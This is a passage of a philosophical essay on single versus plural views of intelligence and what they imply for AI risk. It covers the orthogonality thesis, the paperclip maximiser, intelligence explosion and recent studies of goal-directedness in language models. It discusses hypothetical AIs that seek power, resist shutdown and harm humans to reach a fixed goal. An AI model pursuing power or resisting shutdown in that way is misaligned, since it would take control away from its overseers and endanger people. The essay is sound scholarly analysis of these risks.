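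Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. It doesn't tend to refine a solution once it has found one, and they suggest combining it with a search for the goal. They argue more generally that ambitious goals are poor guides because the steps that lead to them seldom resemble them. In slides for a workshop on innovation, Stanley describes Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by picking the ones they like. One line of pictures led to a skull. When a program tried to breed the skull by rewarding resemblance to it, the results were still terrible after 30,000 generations. The people had picked the earlier pictures because they found them interesting for other reasons.

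This is evidence that choosing what to pursue next can matter more than skill at pursuing it. It is also evidence against the assumption that the best instrumental goal is to get closer to the final goal. The researchers' final goal, a robot that could solve the maze, never changed. Nor is the experiment evidence against maximising, because novelty search also maximises a quantity.

### One capacity with open ends

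The physicist David Deutsch treats intelligence as a single capacity with no fixed aims. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to create explanations of anything that can be explained. On his view, a creature either has this ability or lacks it, much like a computer's ability to run any program. A more advanced alien might think faster or remember more, but we could make up for that with better technology and understand anything it could. Because people create new explanations, they also create new problems and new aims, which neither their genes nor their makers can fix in advance.

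People who call Carlsen more intelligent than the ant make four claims. Deutsch accepts the claim that there is one underlying capacity, but denies that it has the kind of scale a ranking needs. He thinks no universal explainer is more universal than another, so he would place the ant below Carlsen only in the sense that the ant lacks the capacity altogether.

His argument has the same weakness as Hassabis's claim about what a brain could learn without limits, because people with limited time and memory differ a great deal in what they understand. Differences in speed matter to a teacher with thirty pupils and one term. Still, Deutsch's position is coherent. One capacity might explain both the nurse's second career and the invention of jazz, so a pluralist needs a further argument to get from the openness of human ends to many intelligences.

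## Could a superintelligent machine pursue one simple goal?

People's ends can change as they learn, but a machine might become far more capable than any person and still keep the same single end. The standard example, from Bostrom, is an AI whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips. If it were powerful enough, it might use everything within reach, including people, as material for paperclips, even though it hated nobody.

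The example illustrates the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and this protects the thesis from some objections. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be excellent at planning. There might also be moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but a machine might plan superbly without being able to understand them.

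The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, accepts that the thesis is literally false but defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal, as long as the goal is simple enough to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that, although no computer can run AIXI, an agent with its abilities and the goal of making paperclips could presumably design a practical machine with the same goal. He adds that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that even a highly motivated society with a million years to try could not build a capable machine with certain goals.

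That is hard to believe, so the thesis is probably true of possible machines. But we can't infer from it which machines people are likely to build. Bostrom makes the same distinction, though he thinks it would be easier to give an AI a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, than human-like values.

### Does superintelligence need a scale?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

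Some philosophers reject this story because it seems to need a scale of intelligence. Crane denies that any such scale exists, and told Arnold that this also rules out the singularity, the point at which machines surpass us and developments slip out of our control. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that drawing intelligence as an exponential curve requires ordering intelligences along a single axis. They think we are much more likely to get what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls savant systems, which are superhuman at some things and worse than us at others, than a machine that beats us at nearly everything, though they don't rule that out.

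Crane's conclusion doesn't follow. Good's definition compares the machine with people one activity at a time, without adding up a total. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence likewise requires performance far beyond ours in virtually all domains of interest. Armstrong asks whether an AI would exceed the best human at all or almost all tasks. For tasks with no clear measure, such as making art, he would ask whether most people place the AI's work among the very best. If a machine is better than us at every task, it ranks above us however anyone weights the tasks.

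Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that intelligence has many dimensions. He takes an increase in intelligence to mean improving on at least one dimension without getting worse on any other. Someone who holds this view can agree with Crane that Magnus Carlsen and a nurse can't be ranked by intelligence, and still worry about a machine that is better than Carlsen at chess and better than the nurse at nursing.

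An intelligence explosion doesn't require a single scale of intelligence either. It requires each machine to be better than the last at designing machines, and better at other things as well. The second condition might fail, since machines could become superb at designing chips and stay poor at persuading people. AI models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which is some reason to expect broad progress. But developers have been working on many skills at once, and a machine that improved itself might not do the same.

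The critics are right that "virtually all domains of interest" is vague. Suppose a machine beats every person at 98 tasks out of 100 but can't tell a joke or calm a frightened patient. Whether it counts as a superintelligence depends on how much those two tasks matter, but the danger it poses depends more on whether the other 98 include finding flaws in software, making money and misleading people. A savant system could be bad at half the tasks and still be good at those three.

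### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon find a different fault in the case for worrying about superintelligence. They set out the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

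They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise is about general intelligence, and the second is only about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal. If so, the argument is no better than "heavy people weigh a lot, and Tom is a heavy smoker, so Tom weighs a lot".

They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people with general intelligence can think about their goals and change them. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may let the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy the game. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs such as AlphaGo already play Go far better than any person, and they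 threaten nobody, because they have no information about anything beyond the board.

A Go program would have to look beyond the game to become a threat. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved one, AlphaGo+++. According to the standard argument, it could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet on the same argument, it would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, and ask why a program that can reason beyond the game couldn't also question its goal.

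Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental, because it always serves some goal. On this view the line is not arbitrary, because robbing the bank would help the program win and keeping promises for their own sake would not. He also distinguishes considering a claim from accepting it. The program can consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility". But if utility means games won, the claim is false, and a more intelligent program will be less likely to believe it, just as it will be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

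Müller and Cannon's other example supports Häggström better than it supports them. They contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The general takes a much wider view than the soldier, but every change she makes still serves the aim of winning the war.

Häggström also explains why a machine would rarely change its final goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. It will almost always expect more paperclips from its present goal, so it won't switch. There are odd exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the ecosystem goal, and promise 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then switch because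 it would expect more paperclips that way.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never really have had paperclips as its goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer assumes that the machine has one final goal that settles every question, including whether to keep that goal, which is part of what Häggström has to prove. By his reasoning, no machine could count as having replaced its final goal with a better one, whatever it did. Häggström admits that the argument has "a bit of circularity".

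Müller and Cannon also assume that a mind that can think about its goals will be open to changing them. Their evidence is that people sometimes do. But people have many ends and can use some to criticise others, as when someone planning her retirement gives up a year abroad because she would miss her sister. A machine with a single end has no other end it could use to criticise that one.

Objective moral truths could give such a machine an outside standard. Häggström points out that this would work only if such truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them makes the agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Even if all three held, humans might not be safe. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible, in which case a superintelligence should turn matter into whatever produces pleasure most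 efficiently, which would not be human brains. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome.

Häggström has the better case about what is possible. The thesis needs only one coherent example of a highly capable machine with a fixed and foolish goal, and Müller and Cannon don't show that such a machine is impossible. A pluralist may refuse to call it fully intelligent, since it can't think critically about its goal, but it could still outwit us. To show that the danger is likely, though, Häggström would need evidence about how real machines come to have goals.

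### Learning what a paperclip is

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that even a goal like "maximise paperclips", which both sides assume a machine could have, is too vague to program. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, snaps at the first use, or exists only in a simulation. If a paperclip has to be usable for clipping paper, the machine has a reason to leave some paper in the world, and some people to use it.

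From this start Petersen argues that a superintelligence might well turn out to be ethical. His argument has six steps, and he thinks that Bostrom already accepts something close to the first five:

1. Nobody can fully specify a typical final goal in advance.
2. The machine therefore has to learn what its final goal is.
3. It can best do this by looking for a version of the goal that fits coherently with its beliefs and plans.
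4. A coherent agent must share its goals with its own future self.
5. Software can copy and alter itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and any other agent that carries on its goals.
6. The same is true of the past, so the goals of the machine's designers bear on its own, and the designers' goals are tied up with everyone else's.

A machine that looks for coherence among all these goals before it settles on its own is, Petersen suggests, already reasoning ethically.

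The fourth step rules out anyone with the attitude to Tuesdays that Parfit described. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman with this attitude, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there.

The last step of Petersen's argument is the weakest. A daughter can understand why her parents wanted her to become a dentist, and how their hopes shaped her, without wanting to be one. A machine could likewise treat its designers' wishes as facts about where it came from. Coherence alone doesn't seem to require more. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

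Petersen thinks there is about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. Six independent steps, each 82% likely, would give the same figure, so a reader can find every step plausible and still expect the conclusion to be false. He also accepts that some goals may need no learning. He thinks we would be in "serious trouble" if designers specified the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip and a machine with that goal became superintelligent.

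Petersen's second step describes today's language models fairly well. Developers don't write a model's goals into it directly, and whatever goals it has come largely from training. But the developers choose the training text and the rewards, so the model is not reasoning its way to a goal as Petersen imagines.

### Would a simple goal last?

Even if a machine could start with a simple goal, it might not keep it. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that such a goal would not survive training, self-modification and competition, though it accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. As the machine's understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep translating its everyday idea of a paperclip into new terms. It would also have to resist design changes that made it more competitive but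 less devoted to paperclips. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have these burdens, so they would tend to win in the long run.

The essay's best evidence is human history. Evolution gave our ancestors desires for food, sex and status, and their descendants built the Large Hadron Collider. Goals can clearly expand as intelligence increases. But people still have the old desires, and they began with many desires that could combine in new ways.

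Having such a simple goal would also probably be only a small disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser has a good reason to become more intelligent, because it would then get more paperclips, and remembering what a paperclip is would take up very little of a vast mind. Competition also works only while there are competitors. The essay considers whether one machine could get far enough ahead to shut out all the others, and replies that it would still need its intelligence to stay in control. That is true, but it could use that intelligence for the sake of paperclips. A commenter adds that ants have done extremely well without being clever, so competition might favour huge numbers of simple programs that copy themselves quickly.

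Even if the essay is right, it gives pluralists little support. Intelligence for its own sake is also a single goal, and the essay gives no assurance that a machine with that goal would leave humans unharmed.

Other critics think that values are built into intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that emotions and social biases help make intelligence possible, and that the idea of a purely rational superintelligence rests on flawed intuitions. Animals and people may have become intelligent this way, but AI systems have become very good at mathematics without hunger or social emotions such as embarrassment. Still, the argument gives some reason to expect a machine's values to reflect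 how it learned, so the details of its training matter.

### Do trained models hold stable goals?

Nobody has built a machine like Bostrom's, but researchers can study how existing models handle goals. This is difficult partly because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, there is no established way to tell what goals an AI agent has. Its case study uses a very simple goal, reaching a point on a grid. The researchers found a rough map inside the model, and the model's moves broadly fitted it. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough to show how an agent pursues its goals.

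In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of a model that writes computer programs. Each prompt gave it two to four tasks to carry out in order, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, parts of the model that draw information from earlier text, whose combined output showed which task was coming next. The researchers could turn this output into a correct description of the task about 90% of the time, three words or symbols before the model started on it. When they copied the output into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same task in that language.

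Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model doesn't carry this goal forward as it writes, but keeps rereading the instructions, comparing them with the code so far, and working out what is left to do. By changing what the heads read in the middle of a task, they could redirect the model to a different task. A cook with no memory could make a good dinner this way, by going back to the recipe after every step, but would make something else if somebody swapped the recipe. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) similarly argues that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals.

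A goal set by a prompt is much less secure than the one Bostrom's machine would protect. But the experiments used small tasks that the prompt spelled out, so they don't show whether training also gives models goals of their own, which a change of prompt would not remove.

Mistakes are another source of evidence. A model that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while the errors of a model with no consistent goal should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula:

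error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers spread around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its average squared error is 16. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16, so its average squared error is also 16. The first model is completely consistent, while the second is what Hägele and colleagues call incoherent.

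Hägele and colleagues gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, questions in science and AI safety as well as programming tasks, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent than the smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less, on the hardest questions. The researchers expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

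The evidence for that forecast is weak. Scattered answers show that an ability is unreliable, but the goal behind them may be stable. A student who gives a different answer each time she tries a hard physics problem may want the right answer every time. The scattered share of a model's errors can also grow while the model improves, if its consistent errors shrink faster.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that a single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. This suggests that preferences become more consistent as models grow, but not that models have one simple goal. A utility function can cover any number of goods, and a model's answers to hypothetical questions may not match what it does as an agent.

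Models also behave differently from people when they choose their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model varied little. Sticking with the first thing that works is narrow behaviour, but it may be only a shortcut within one task. The similarity between runs is more worrying, because thousands of copies of a model could all make the same bad choice.

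### What the two views imply for AI risk

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that people's views of intelligence also affect which laws they want. Those who think of it as one universal process, and fear a superintelligence with coherent goals, tend to favour rules based on a system's capability, such as licences. Pluralists, who worry more about particular uses, such as biased software in criminal justice, favour separate rules for each use. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach because it sorts systems by how people use them. But the Act also places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, so lawmakers can combine the two approaches.

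Neither view of intelligence implies the fears that usually go with it. If intelligence is a single capacity, machines may come to have far more of it than we do, but their goals will still depend on how people build and train them. Those who expect disaster usually add that almost any final goal would give a machine a reason to seek power and avoid being turned off, since both would help it achieve the goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reports that the claim about power does not yet have a satisfactory general proof. The claim is still plausible for many particular goals. For example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips could probably make more of them if it controlled the steelworks.

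AI could also be dangerous if pluralism is true. A machine might learn to break into power stations while still failing at things a child can do, and people might dismiss it because of those failures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Schneider's warning that anyone who expects to see human-like AI before superintelligence may be caught off guard. Danger would also be harder to measure, because if no overall score means much, testers have to check each dangerous ability separately, and they may not think of all of them.

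A machine with many ends is also not necessarily safer than one with a single end. People have many ends, and in pursuing them they have driven many other species to extinction, mostly without meaning to. A machine that valued knowledge, beauty and paperclips might treat us much the same way if it did not also value our welfare. Even Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument, think a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.
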